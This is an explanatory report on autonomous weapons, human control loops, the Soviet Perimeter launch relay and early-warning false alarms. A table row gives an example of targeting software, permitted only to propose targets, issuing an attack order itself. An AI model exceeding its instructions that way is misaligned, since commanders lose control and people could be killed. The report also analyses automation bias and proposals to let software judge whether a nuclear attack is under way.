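# Fully automated weapons and the loss of human awareness: launch systems, autonomous weapons and human control

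## Automation, autonomy and the ways people lose track of a weapon

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. Armed forces have used such weapons for decades. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a paper from the US advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, lists four: the Phalanx gun that defends ships at close range, the US Navy's Aegis combat system, the Patriot air and missile defence system, and Harpy-type loitering munitions, which circle over an area until they find a target and then dive into it. All four predate the recent advances in artificial intelligence. The original Harpy, from the early 1990s, simply homes in on radar transmissions.

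Nuclear forces use another kind of automation, in which computers process warnings of a missile attack and networks carry launch orders. The Soviet Union also built Perimeter, a system for passing on those orders after an attack had killed the country's leaders. With either type of weapon, a state might use force without any person knowing of it, understanding it or being able to stop it. Whether that can happen depends on which parts of an attack a machine carries out and what the people around it can see.

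### The steps of an attack

An attack has six steps: detecting an object, identifying it, tracking its movement, selecting it as a target, firing, and assessing the result. The order varies a little, since a radar often has to track an object for some time before anyone can tell what it is. People and machines can share these steps, as they do in a Patriot battery, the US Army unit that shoots down aircraft and ballistic missiles. The battery has a radar on a trailer, eight launchers, and an engagement control station, a truck-mounted shelter where the crew works at consoles linked to the weapons control computer.

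The machine does all the detection and tracking. According to the U.S. Army's *Patriot Air Defense System*, the radar searches the sky and sends its data to the computer, and each object is then labelled unknown, friendly or hostile. Another U.S. Army manual explains that identification can be automatic or manual, and that this choice is separate from the choice of how the battery fires. People who take part in identification can apply outside information and context that the radar lacks, as Hawley (2017) describes in *Patriot Wars*. Hawley is an engineering psychologist who has worked on army air defence for more than 35 years.

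The software next works out which hostile objects pose a threat and in what order to engage them, and shows the crew the result. A switch determines whether the battery is in semi-automatic mode, in which it will not fire until an operator authorises the engagement, or automatic mode, in which it will fire unless an operator halts it. The U.S. Army's *Patriot Battalion and Battery Operations* confirms that the operator can override any automatic decision. According to Herrera and Foltynova's *How the Patriot Air Defense System Works*, preparing a missile takes less than nine seconds. The computer steers the interceptor towards the target until the missile's own seeker finds it, and an operator can still abort the missile in flight. Finally, the crew has to judge whether the interceptor destroyed the target and whether to fire again.

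Switching from semi-automatic to automatic mode means that an operator who does nothing permits the shot instead of preventing it. In either mode, the operator is judging a picture that the radar and computer have already assembled. If the computer has labelled a friendly aircraft as a hostile missile, an operator who authorises the shot is authorising an attack on the wrong target.

Patriot's automatic mode also gives operators few points at which to influence the engagement logic while it runs. Hawley calls it "mostly an all-or-none operating mode". A contractor's engineer told him that this logic came from Safeguard, a US system of the 1970s for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Safeguard's operators gave approval, and the computer then controlled the battle. Patriot operates at lower altitudes, where there are more aircraft and more ambiguous radar tracks, so misidentification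 is more likely. The Army's first guidance was therefore to leave the automatic mode off. Ballistic missiles strengthened the case for using it, because in Hawley's judgement those engagements are too complex and too short for a person to direct each step.

### Three adjectives and three loops

Neither ordinary speakers nor specialists use "automatic", "automated" and "autonomous" consistently. One workable distinction is that an automatic device gives one fixed response to one trigger, as a landmine explodes under pressure, while an automated system follows prewritten rules through a longer series of steps, as Patriot does when it ranks threats. "Autonomous" describes a weapon's function, which is to select and attack targets without further human intervention, however simple or sophisticated its software. A Patriot battery in automatic mode is therefore both automated and autonomous.

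The US military uses functional definitions of this kind in *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), the U.S. Department of Defense directive that governs such weapons. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) explains that the categories are based on the operator's role in selecting and engaging targets, not on technical sophistication.

The more familiar terms describe a person's role in a control loop. With a human in the loop, the weapon cannot attack a target until a person selects and authorises it. With a human on the loop, the weapon attacks by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With a human out of the loop, the weapon attacks by itself and nobody can stop it. Patriot has a human in the loop in semi-automatic mode. In automatic mode, it has a human on the loop only while somebody is watching and has time to act.

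The meanings of these terms vary between documents. Hawley uses "autonomy" only for systems in which people cannot intervene, whereas the Pentagon directive counts a weapon as autonomous even when an operator supervises it. The Congressional Research Service equates the directive's autonomous category with "out of the loop" and then treats supervised weapons separately. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* quotes Raytheon, Patriot's manufacturer, as offering "man-in-the-loop (human) override". Under the definitions above, the power to override puts a person on the loop, so readers could mistake Raytheon's phrase for a promise that a person approves each shot.

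According to Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, officials often cite a human-in-the-loop requirement that does not exist in US policy. The directive instead calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Congressional Research Service (2026) explains that a person can satisfy this by assessing the environment and deciding to deploy the weapon, which can then operate autonomously. This is advance delegation: a person authorises a class of attacks beforehand without knowing the particular target, time or place.

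The line between a person selecting a target and delegating that choice to the weapon is hard to draw. Under the directive, a semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. Such a group can be a particular formation of enemy tanks, but not a model of tank. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, an analysis from July 2026, describes a hypothetical case in which a brigade sends a drone swarm against a tank formation that reconnaissance aircraft saw twenty minutes earlier. The tanks have scattered by the time the drones arrive. If the drones then hunt for single tanks nearby, it is unclear whether they are still attacking what the operator selected.

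The same article shows that how a weapon is classified in these terms can depend on policy as much as on engineering. Anduril, a US arms company, has marketed its Altius drones as having an operator on the loop, because the drone can carry out a whole mission by itself. But its chief executive said in 2023 that an operator must make the final decision to engage. An outside observer could not tell from the drone alone which arrangement a unit was using, and the unit could change the arrangement without replacing the drone.

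### How missile warning works

Nuclear forces spread the steps of an attack over much greater distances. Early-warning systems use satellites, radars and computers to detect missile launches and report them to commanders. *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025) treats these systems as part of nuclear command, control and communications, the arrangements that give leaders timely warning and let them carry out their nuclear plans.

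Satellites normally detect a launch first. Their infrared sensors can pick out the hot exhaust of a large rocket, often within about a minute, and its movement shows roughly where the missile came from and which way it is heading. The rocket motors burn for only a few minutes. The missile then coasts through space without a plume for the sensors to follow, so ground radars have to take over. They send out radio pulses and measure the echoes to find the missile's position and speed, from which a computer can calculate where it will come down. Radar confirmation arrives some minutes after the first satellite report, because the curve of the Earth hides a distant missile from an ordinary radar until it has climbed high enough. An intercontinental missile needs about half an hour to reach its target. One launched from a submarine close to shore may need ten or fifteen minutes, or less.

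Using two kinds of sensor helps protect against false alarms because different things cause errors in each. For example, a glint of sunlight can look like a rocket plume to an infrared sensor, but it produces no radar echo. The protection is weaker if both sets of data pass through the same computer, since a fault there can corrupt everything that commanders see.

States can plan to respond to warning in three ways:

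- Launch on warning means firing nuclear missiles on sensor evidence of an attack before any warhead has landed. Where writers contrast it with launch under attack, one type of sensor is enough.
- Launch under attack also means firing before warheads land, but only after two independent types of sensor agree.
- Riding out an attack means waiting until warheads have exploded and then retaliating with whatever forces have survived.

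Launching early and riding out an attack carry different risks. Su and colleagues distinguish false positives, in which a system reports an attack that is not happening, from false negatives, in which it misses a real one. A state that plans to launch early risks starting a nuclear war over a false positive. False negatives matter less to a state that plans to ride out an attack before retaliating, since the explosions would provide the evidence. But that state needs weapons that survive, for example in submarines at sea, and somebody alive with working communications to give the order. Doubt that anyone would be alive and able to send the order is the main motive for a system like Perimeter.

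All five nuclear-weapon states under the Non-Proliferation Treaty have made commitments on human control over nuclear use, according to the Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* (2026), though they have no agreed definitions of how they may use AI tools in nuclear operations. A president who personally orders a launch is in the loop by any definition, but has seen no incoming missile, only a report from sensors and software, and has minutes to decide whether to believe it.

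### Authority and awareness

Who may order a use of force is a separate question from who knows that it is happening. In Hawley's diagram of Patriot operations, an Air Force controlling authority grants permission to engage, and a battalion headquarters coordinates several batteries. Inside the control station, according to course slides from MIT OpenCourseWare (2004), a tactical control officer identifies the target and decides whether to engage, and an assistant fires the missile. The person with the most authority may be far from the radar screen, where the person watching may have no right to start an attack.

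A commander's authorisation can also remain in force after his knowledge of the situation is out of date. If he authorises an attack on Monday that takes place on Thursday, he cannot know when he authorises it what will be in front of the weapon. With an autonomous weapon, the operator may not know precisely which target it will strike, or when and where, according to a survey of the debate by the Turkish news outlet Anews.

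A person responsible for a weapon can be unaware of four things, and each calls for a different remedy. First, they may not know that the system is active, or that it is free to fire without another order. The Pentagon directive addresses this by requiring clear feedback on the system's status and a clear indication of which actions belong to the operator and which to the system. Second, they may not know what the weapon will hit. Limits on area, duration and type of target reduce that uncertainty without removing it. Third, they may not know why the system chose a target, so the directive calls for data sources that relevant personnel can audit and explain. Fourth, they may not know that the weapon has fired. Only a working link back from the weapon, or some other observation of the attack, can tell them.

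Knowing all four does not guarantee control, because a crew may watch a launch and understand exactly what is going wrong but have no time to stop it. The table lists seven ways in which people can lose awareness, or have it only when it is too late to act.

| Route | What the person lacks | Illustration |
|---|---|---|
| Advance delegation | The particular target, time and place | A commander releases a munition to attack any radar that switches on in a given area. |
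| Mistaken mode setting | Knowledge that the system can fire without another order | A crew waits to be asked for approval while the switch is set to automatic. |
| Approval without understanding | The reason for the attack | An officer approves a proposed target after seeing only a name and a score. |
| Lost communications link | Knowledge of what the weapon is doing, and the means to recall it | A drone passes behind a hill, loses its radio signal and continues its attack. |
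| Speed beyond human reaction | Time to understand or intervene | A ship's gun opens fire before the officer on watch has read the alert. |
| False data or intrusion | A true picture of what is there | An intruder inserts an aircraft that does not exist into a radar display. |
| A machine exceeding its instructions | Knowledge that it is acting outside its task | Software with permission only to propose targets sends an attack order itself. |

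People can lose track of a weapon through delegation or speed, the first and fifth routes in the table, even when nothing malfunctions. The Pentagon directive's definition of "failure" includes human error, degraded communications, coding errors, cyber-attacks, jamming and spoofing. But a loitering munition that finds a radar its commander did not know about, or a gun that fires faster than its crew can think, may have worked exactly as its designers intended. Better engineering can make such weapons more reliable, but it does not give the commander the missing knowledge.

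A human in the loop can still approve the use of a weapon without understanding the situation, or on the basis of false data. The person selects, authorises and perhaps presses the button, which satisfies every formal requirement. Training only partly protects against a misleading display. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, published by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, examines the tendency to accept a machine's output against other available evidence. It found that interfaces contribute to this bias even among users as highly trained as pilots.

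When a weapon loses its communications link, what it does next depends on how its designers programmed it. In the 2012 version of its directive, the U.S. Department of Defense required that semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms not select new targets by themselves after losing contact. The 2023 version has a broader rule that a system must end an engagement or obtain further input from an operator if it cannot complete the engagement within its commander's intended limits. Jamming may leave ending the attack as the only option, which gives a military that expects jamming a reason to want a weapon that continues the attack without contact.

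## Automated nuclear launch systems: what documents and officials disclose

Perimeter is the Soviet system for passing on launch orders after the leaders' deaths, and a dead communications line counts as grounds for firing. Engineers began work on it in the 1970s. Neither the Soviet Union nor Russia has published its design, so outsiders know about it only from a handful of former officers, engineers and party officials, most of whom spoke to American researchers between 1990 and 2009. They disagree about whether the system needed a person at all. Some call the whole system "Dead Hand", while others use that name only for a fully automatic version.

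Soviet planners had good reason to doubt that a launch order would get through. *Soviet Strategic Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, 1995), a doctoral thesis based on interviews with Soviet officials, includes estimates from Aleksei Kalashnikov, who had chaired a science and technology committee in the Strategic Rocket Forces, which operated the land-based missiles. He calculated that the country could launch only 2 percent of its missiles after a full-scale attack. The rocket forces' research institute put the figure at 10 percent. A single military cable linked Moscow with the Far East. The General Staff, the highest military body, had spent the early 1970s making sure that nobody could launch without authority. General Andriian Danilevich, a planner on the staff, told Hines that ensuring someone could launch was "the opposite question".

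### From activation to launch

Perimeter is normally off. *Russia's Doomsday Weapons* (Blair, 1993) reports that in a crisis, the General Staff would send a "fail deadly" message to a radio station in a bunker about 40 miles south of Moscow. The message contains part of the missile unlock codes, which the General Staff otherwise withholds from lower commands. Once the station has received it, the station can order a launch without further communication from Moscow. Blair, then at the Brookings Institution, based this account on interviews with Russians who had designed and operated the system, and says that US officials confirmed key details.

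The apparatus then checks for signs of nuclear explosions. The witnesses' lists of sensors differ slightly, but most include some combination of light, ground shock, radiation and air pressure. An earthquake, for example, shakes the ground without producing a flash or a burst of radiation. Hines asked General Varfolomei Korobushin, who had been in charge of the rocket forces' control systems, whether an earthquake could set the system off. Korobushin replied only that the system was not on, which leaves open whether an earthquake could trigger it during a crisis.

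The system then checks for contact with the General Staff. In Blair's account, electronic devices register a break in communications. IEEE Spectrum's *Russia's Doomsday Device Supposedly Still Active and Being Upgraded* quotes a fuller account by the journalist Nicholas Thompson, whose main source was Valery Yarynich, a former colonel who helped to build Perimeter. If the line was still working and 15 minutes to an hour passed without further signs of attack, the system would shut down, on the assumption that officials were alive to give the order themselves. If the line was dead, launch authority would pass to whoever was on duty in a protected bunker, who might be a minister sent there for the crisis or a 25-year-old junior officer.

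David Hoffman, who wrote the late Cold War history *The Dead Hand*, described the bunker in an interview that Daily Kos (2009) reproduced. Three or four duty officers sat in a concrete globe deep under a small town outside Moscow. Their checklist had three conditions: the system was switched on, they had lost all contact with the Kremlin and the commanders, and there was seismic and other evidence of nuclear strikes. If all three were met, the officers had the power to launch.

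The bunker officers would have sent the launch order to a small number of command rockets carrying radio transmitters, rather than directly to the intercontinental missiles. According to Korobushin, the command rockets' silos could withstand a pressure of 240 kilograms per square centimetre, against something over 100 for the other missiles' silos. In Blair's account, a buried low-frequency antenna as far as 600 miles away sends these rockets the launch order. They then launch themselves across the missile fields and, during a flight of about 30 minutes, broadcast orders that the combat missiles obey without any action by their own crews. The bunker officers were therefore the last people who could have had a real choice about the launch.

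### The test of November 1984

The best evidence that the relay worked is a test on 13 November 1984. US intelligence tracked two Soviet long-range missiles launched 40 minutes apart and at first saw nothing unusual in them. Blair reconstructed the sequence from his interviews. The General Staff, working from a simulated war room in Leningrad, sent the activating message to the radio station in the Moscow military district. The station sent a launch order to an SS-20 missile, fitted out as a communications rocket, at the Kapustin Yar test site. The rocket flew within radio range of SS-18 missiles in Kazakhstan and relayed the order. One SS-18 then launched from its silo and flew to a test area on the Kamchatka peninsula.

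The American tracking data fit this account, but two launches 40 minutes apart could have other explanations, and the link between them comes from Blair's interviewees. The test also covered only part of the system. The sensors had no explosion to detect, since nobody had attacked Leningrad or Moscow. Blair also does not describe what, if anything, the people at the radio station did between receiving the message and sending the order, which is the interval the witnesses disagree about.

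### Did anybody have to act?

The War Zone's *No, The United States Doesn’t Have An Automatic “Dead Hand” Trigger* notes that for years experts described Perimeter as entirely automatic. Much of the testimony is in *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull, 1995), a study for the Pentagon that prints the interview records. Yarynich's version comes from Thompson, as reported in ABC News' *Russia's 'Doomsday Machine' Still Ready for Action?* (2009).

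| Witness | Connection with the system | Did a crew have to act once it was on? | Did it enter service? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blair's interviewees (unnamed) | Designers and operators | A small team carried out "mechanical procedures" | Yes |
| Yarynich | Helped to build it | Yes, officers in a bunker held the authority to launch | Yes |
| Korobushin | Ran the rocket forces' control systems | No, nobody needed to push a button | Yes |
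| Vitalii Kataev | Adviser on strategic arms to the party's Central Committee | No, sensors would fire the command rockets | Yes |
| Viktor Surikov | Designed the sensor trigger | No, in his design | No, the chief of the General Staff rejected the trigger |
| Danilevich | Planned strategy on the General Staff | Unclear | Command rockets yes, automatic trigger no |

Korobushin and Kataev, the two named witnesses for a working system with no crew, are not independent of each other. Hines interviewed Korobushin in December 1992 in Kataev's office, with Kataev taking part. Hines and his co-authors say they tried to question people separately, to keep them from influencing each other, but sometimes could not. Both interviews survive only as notes.

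Surikov had the most direct knowledge of the trigger, because he and his subordinates designed it. In September 1993 he told Hines and colleagues that his institute's director and the party secretary for military industry had both approved the design. But he said Marshal Sergei Akhromeev, then probably chief of the General Staff, rejected it on the advice of a trusted general, and it "was never realized". The general was Korobushin, who had told Hines nine months earlier that such a system was in place. Either one of them was wrong, or they were talking about different devices. Surikov would have known what happened to his own design but might not have known about another team's.

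Danilevich's testimony is less clear than later summaries suggest. He first described a rocket that launched after seismic activity had shown a massive hit, but did not say who or what launched it. Asked again about a fully automatic system, he said that the General Staff had considered the idea and rejected it because it could cause an accidental nuclear war. Another general told Hines that Danilevich was among the best informed people in the armed forces on strategy, and that Korobushin knew the technical side but not always the context of his orders. A launch trigger involves both strategy and technology, so this comparison doesn't clearly favor either man's account.

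Hines concluded that the Soviet Union very probably deployed the command rockets, and that the automatic trigger reached the design stage and possibly a prototype. Burr and Savranskaya (2009), in *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure*, also leave open whether the automatic version entered service, and cite Blair and the historian Steven Zaloga for the view that it did. Hoffman's account could reconcile most of the testimony. He says that the Soviets drew up plans for full automation, which they called Dead Hand, but kept the officers in the bunker because leaving the decision to a computer seemed too risky. If he is right, Surikov's rejected trigger belonged to the abandoned plan, and Blair's "small team" and Hoffman's duty officers may be the same people. The testimony of Korobushin and Kataev is still inconsistent with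 this account.

This version seems the most likely, but it leaves open how much choice the officers had. Hoffman told ABC News that some people expect that soldiers drilled to follow orders would launch the rockets without hesitation, while others think they would stop and deliberate. The officers would have been in the loop, but with almost no way to find out whether the checklist was right. By the time the decision reached them, they would have lost contact with everyone who could tell them what was happening, and their evidence of an attack would have come from the same sensors that triggered the transfer of authority.

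Several details have only one source. Surikov alone reports Akhromeev's refusal. Only Kataev says that each command rocket was tied to its own cluster of missiles, with its own local sensors, and his description includes no check for contact with Moscow. The waiting period of up to an hour comes from Thompson's article. Hoffman describes a crew of three or four, whereas the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, summarising Thompson, describes a single man with a launch button. The date is also uncertain. According to Hines's text, which relies partly on Kataev, the automatic system was operational by the late 1970s, but in the interview record Kataev commits himself only to the early 1980s. The date most often given for Perimeter's entry into service is January 1985.

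Russian officials have added little since. In December 2011 General Sergei Karakaev, the commander of the rocket forces, told the newspaper *Komsomolskaya Pravda* that Perimeter existed and was on combat duty. On 31 July 2025 Dmitry Medvedev, a former president and deputy chairman of Russia's Security Council, responded to remarks by Donald Trump by writing on Telegram about how dangerous the "Dead Hand" could be, while calling it non-existent in the same sentence. The next day Trump said he had ordered two nuclear submarines moved. Medvedev's post was a taunt and is not evidence of whether the system still runs or how many people it needs.

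### A way to avoid deciding in minutes

Perimeter's builders said it would make a Soviet launch less likely. By the mid-1970s the Soviet Union had missiles it could launch before American warheads arrived. Korobushin told Hines and colleagues that commanders did not consider an attack confirmed until radar had tracked the missiles, about 14 minutes before impact, and that an order took 13 seconds to travel from Moscow to all the launch sites. The leaders therefore had a little over ten minutes to decide. If they waited any longer, they might be dead and their missiles destroyed.

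Soviet leaders had reason to distrust warnings of an attack. Danilevich recalled false alarms caused by flocks of geese, and in 1983 satellites gave a false warning of American missiles. The leaders also did not want the responsibility for a launch. Burr and Savranskaya retell one general's memory of a 1972 exercise in which Leonid Brezhnev trembled when asked to push a button and wanted to be told that it was definitely an exercise.

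Perimeter gave such a leader a third choice besides launching and doing nothing. He could switch it on and wait. If the warning was true, the country would retaliate without him, and if it was false, no warheads would land and nothing would happen. History News Network's *Russians had an actual Doomsday Machine* reproduces a passage in which Yarynich says, "We remove unique responsibility from high politicians and the military." Another of Thompson's sources, Zheleznyakov, said that the point was to cool down the "hotheads", according to WarfareSims' *Perimeter, again*. Blair told ABC News in 2009 that, by relieving the pressure, Perimeter had in a sense "made everyone safer".

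There are two reasons to be careful with the explanation that the system was meant to restrain Soviet leaders. First, it appears in the accounts of 2009, but Korobushin and Kataev did not mention it in the early 1990s. When Hines asked about a 1980 US directive that had suggested targeting Soviet leaders early in a war, Korobushin brought up the system, with some anger, and said such a strike would have been futile. Second, people who built a doomsday machine have an interest in remembering it as a safety device. Still, a system can both ensure retaliation and restrain leaders, and the argument for restraint holds whoever thought of it.

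The other reason is that the Soviet Union kept its capacity to launch on warning. Blair (2014) describes this and Perimeter as parallel efforts, and Korobushin was proud of the 13 seconds. Perimeter allowed a leader to wait but did not require it, and waiting meant trusting a system that nobody could test against a real attack. Switching it on also created a risk, because a nuclear accident combined with a communications failure might then look like the end of the government. Blair wrote in 1993 that the chance of an accidental launch was impossible to know but clearly rose in a crisis.

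### Why keep it secret?

In Stanley Kubrick's film *Dr. Strangelove*, the Soviet Union builds a doomsday machine but fails to announce it in time, which defeats its purpose. Thompson, quoted in The Dish's *The Soviet Doomsday Machine* (2009), raises the same objection to Perimeter, since a threat of certain retaliation can only deter an enemy who knows about it. He answers that the Soviets were secretive by habit, feared that the Americans would find a way to disable the system, and had built it partly to deter themselves. Only the last answer meets the objection, because the system can deter Soviet leaders as long as they know about it.

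Because Perimeter was secret, it did not deter the United States. Soviet officials relied on general threats instead. Danilevich told Hines that they announced at every level that a single American nuclear weapon would bring a full response, though the leaders "would have gathered together to discuss what to do". American planners could reasonably suspect this. An American president who believed that killing the Soviet leaders would prevent retaliation would have been wrong, but Moscow had not told him so. As late as 2009, when Thompson described Perimeter to James Woolsey, a former CIA director, Woolsey said he hoped to God the Soviets had been more sensible than that.

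### The American arrangements

The United States had command rockets first. Its Emergency Rocket Communications System put a radio transmitter on a Minuteman missile so that Strategic Air Command could still send orders to its forces after an attack on its ground stations. The Air Force retired the system in 1991. Danilevich regarded the Soviet rockets as a copy of the idea, and The War Zone also calls the two systems very similar. But a person had to launch the American rocket and crews had to carry out the order it transmitted, whereas Perimeter, as Blair describes it, bypassed the crews.

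The United States also had seismic and radiation sensors around the world to detect nuclear explosions. According to Thompson's article, which the blog Xeno (2009) reposted in part, it never connected them to its missiles, for fear of an accident. Instead, presidents from the 1950s onwards prepared for the loss of national leaders by authorizing certain military commanders in advance to order nuclear retaliation under set conditions. Blair lists these conditions as loss of contact with national leaders and signs of nuclear explosions on American soil. He says that mid-grade as well as senior generals and admirals received this authority. The journalist Eric Schlosser later obtained declassified documents that set out the terms. In 1993 Blair could trace the practice up to at least the mid-1980s and presumed that it continued. Whether any such authority exists today is not public.

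Blair contrasts this with Soviet practice, writing that giving generals the power to launch was "anathema" in a political culture of control from the top. But if Hoffman is right about the bunker, the Soviets did delegate that power under almost the same conditions as the Americans, though to fewer people and for a shorter time. An American general who held this authority could have consulted other commanders, used whatever reports were still coming in, and chosen how to respond. But he also held it in peacetime, and each additional officer who held it was another person who could start a nuclear war by misreading a communications failure. The Soviet system was more tightly controlled until somebody switched it on, after which it left less room for human judgement.

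### A proposal for an American "dead hand"

Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, two American specialists in nuclear strategy, proposed that the United States build an automated system of its own in *America Needs a "Dead Hand"*, a 2019 article in the online journal *War on the Rocks*. They argued that hypersonic weapons and stealthy cruise missiles were shortening the time between the detection of an attack and its arrival, so that a president might be unable to understand the warning, choose a response and send the order in time. They suggested a system based on artificial intelligence, with responses decided in advance, that "detects, decides, and directs strategic forces" fast enough to act within the shorter time.

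The name "dead hand" is misleading for Lowther and McGiffin's proposal, because Perimeter, the Soviet system known by that name, waited for nuclear explosions in every account. A system that detects an attack and decides on the response before the warheads land is automated launch on warning, and it would be exposed to every false alarm from its sensors. It would also lack the one feature of Perimeter that its builders defended as a safeguard, which is that a leader who doubted a warning could wait to see whether it was real without losing the ability to retaliate. Under Lowther and McGiffin's proposal, the president would choose the responses in advance but delegate to software the judgment of whether an attack was happening.

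Within weeks, Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan gave the most direct official reply. Shanahan, who ran the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center and promoted AI for most military purposes, said that nuclear command and control was the one area where he hesitated, and that the United States did not need what the article proposed. Luke O'Brien also argued against the proposal in the same journal, in *Whither Skynet?*. Improvements in AI have not removed two weaknesses in the proposal. First, the United States keeps missile submarines at sea that an attacker cannot reliably find, so it does not have to fire within minutes to be able to retaliate. A better remedy for the problem that Lowther and McGiffin describe may be to make sure that an order can reach those submarines after an attack. Second, there is no record of real nuclear attacks from which a model could learn, so developers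 would have to train and test it on simulations and missile tests. A state that doubts its own forces would survive an attack would find the argument for automation more tempting.

### AI in nuclear command today

Officials who want AI in nuclear command describe more modest uses. The functions under discussion are mostly sorting sensor data, keeping communications working and preparing plans. In October 2024 General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, which is responsible for American nuclear forces, said that AI could inform commanders faster but that a person must always make the decision. Governments have made similar pledges.

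Sorting sensor data comes first because satellites and radars collect more than analysts can examine. A model can flag a rocket plume or a missile truck that has left its garrison. In communications, software could route a message through a damaged network or detect an intruder. In planning, it could recalculate which weapons can reach which targets when a submarine or bomber moves, which takes human planners a long time.

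None of these uses gives software the authority to launch, but their risks differ. A bad communications route delays a message, and if someone notices, they can resend it. A mistake in sorting sensor data is harder to catch because commanders and the president, like a Patriot crew, start from the machine's label. With ten minutes to decide, they may not have time to check the raw data. Planning software has a less visible influence, since a president is unlikely to ask for an option it leaves out.

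Most of what an outsider would need to judge the risk remains secret. The United States does not publish which models its nuclear command uses, their error rates, or whether any of their output feeds into the assessment used to tell a president that an attack is under way. Russia and China disclose less. There is no public evidence that any state has given an AI system the power to order a nuclear launch. That is less reassuring than it may seem, because Perimeter's test took place in plain view of American sensors in 1984, but Blair's description of what it was for did not appear until nine years later.

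## False alarms in nuclear early warning

Early-warning computers have produced several false alarms of nuclear attack. Five come up in almost every discussion: a radar echo from the Moon in October 1960, exercise data on live American screens in November 1979, a faulty computer chip in June 1980, a Soviet satellite alarm in September 1983, and a Norwegian research rocket in January 1995. People recognised each alarm as false, but accounts differ on how close anyone came to believing them. The evidence is best for 1979 and 1980, because the US government has declassified much of its correspondence and two senators held an inquiry. For 1983 and 1995, the evidence is mostly interviews and press reports.

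### How an American alarm climbed

By the late 1970s, American warning data went to four command posts. NORAD, the joint US-Canadian air and space defence command inside Cheyenne Mountain in Colorado, received all of it. Strategic Air Command in Nebraska, the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon and a reserve centre in Maryland received some data directly from the sensors, along with NORAD's analysis. Marsh (1985), in *The Probability of Accidental Nuclear War*, a US Navy lieutenant's thesis, describes three conference calls that officers used to assess a possible attack:

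- In a Missile Display Conference, the duty officers at the four posts compared what they could see and checked it with the radar and satellite ground stations. Any of the four could call one.
- A Threat Assessment Conference added senior officers, including the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and could start steps to protect the forces. NORAD's commander stated high or low confidence that the attack was real. High confidence normally required two different types of sensor to agree.
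- A Missile Attack Conference brought in the president, who would decide whether to launch. Nobody had ever called one when Marsh wrote.

Strategic Air Command could act sooner, ordering bomber crews to their aircraft or into the air without waiting for the president, because it could call the bombers back.

Marsh obtained the number of conferences in each year from NORAD.

| Year | Routine Missile Display Conferences | Missile Display Conferences on possible threats | Threat Assessment Conferences |
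|---|---|---|---|
| 1977 | 1,567 | 43 | 0 |
| 1978 | 1,009 | 70 | 2 |
| 1979 | 1,544 | 78 | 2 |
| 1980 | 3,815 | 149 | 2 |
| 1981 | 2,851 | 186 | 0 |
| 1982 | 3,716 | 218 | 0 |
| 1983 | 3,294 | 255 | 0 |

In those seven years there were 999 conferences on possible threats and six Threat Assessment Conferences. The number of possible threats rose almost sixfold, but Marsh attributes this to more sensitive sensors, more Soviet missile tests and new rules on when to hold a conference, rather than to a less reliable system. Most events were easy to judge. Duty officers quickly dismissed most Soviet test launches because the missiles were heading somewhere harmless, according to Pentagon briefing notes from 1980 published by the National Security Archive, a Washington research institute that collects declassified documents. A few events lasted long enough for Strategic Air Command to alert crews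 or start engines.

The causes of five of the six Threat Assessment Conferences are known. Two were the alarms of November 1979 and 3 June 1980, and the other three are described in declassified memos by Colonel William Odom, military assistant to the national security adviser Zbigniew Brzezinski. In June 1978, according to *Daily Report Item* (Odom 1978), a conference ended after seven minutes when NORAD found a computer mistake in one of its radar systems. On 3 October 1979, a West Coast radar reported "with high confidence" that a submarine had launched a missile that would land 150 nautical miles off Oregon, as Odom told Brzezinski that day in *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning* (Odom 1979). According to the National Security Archive's *New Information on False Missile Alerts*, the radar, at Mount Hebo, had misread an object from space. In March 1980, according to *Threat Assessment Conference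 Call on Missile Warning* (Odom 1980), real missiles took off from the area of the Kurile Islands, and the possible path of one included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon.

These memos contradict Marsh's statement that in all six cases the sensor sites had no sign of a launch on their displays. In October 1979 the sensor site itself raised the alarm, and in March 1980 the launches were real. The six conferences therefore had several causes, which matters for the probability models that treat them as repetitions of one kind of event.

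### The Moon, October 1960

On 5 October 1960 a radar in Greenland, part of the new Ballistic Missile Early Warning System, reported dozens of Soviet missiles heading for North America. It had detected the Moon rising over Norway. An echo from the Moon takes about two and a half seconds to return, and by then the radar has sent out more pulses. If the equipment matches the echo with one of those later pulses, the delay appears much shorter and the object much closer than they really are.

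Gulf News' *The Sun, the Moon and a 46-Cent Chip* repeats a claim by the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, that the radar's report of an attack put NORAD on its maximum alert level. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), which draws on a declassified history of American warning systems, mentions only a report of an attack that people quickly understood to be false. No official minute-by-minute account is public, so it is hard to say how high the alert level rose. The radar was working, and the signal was a real echo from the Moon. The system had not been given the information it needed to anticipate that echo, which any of its operators could have supplied.

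### Exercise data at NORAD, November 1979

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the Pentagon and the reserve centre in Maryland showed the kind of massive Soviet strike that American planners most feared. Officers convened a Threat Assessment Conference. According to PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age*, the underground launch centres for Minuteman missiles received a preliminary warning and at least ten fighters took off. The president's airborne command post also took off without the president on board. The Union of Concerned Scientists recounts that, six minutes after the alarm began, satellite data had not confirmed any missiles and officers at the radar sites said they could see none.

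NORAD was testing its computers with software that simulated a Soviet attack, and the simulated attack "was inexplicably transferred into the regular warning display", according to the National Security Archive. The Archive calls the usual explanation, that someone put a training tape into the wrong computer, a distortion. The GAO, the auditing agency of the US Congress, similarly found in 1981 that test data had entered the operational system by accident. NORAD investigated for four months, using a board that worked like an aircraft accident inquiry, and ran its last test on 14 February 1980, according to a report in the National Security Archive's collection (1980). NORAD's commander later acknowledged that nobody could reproduce the exact failure.

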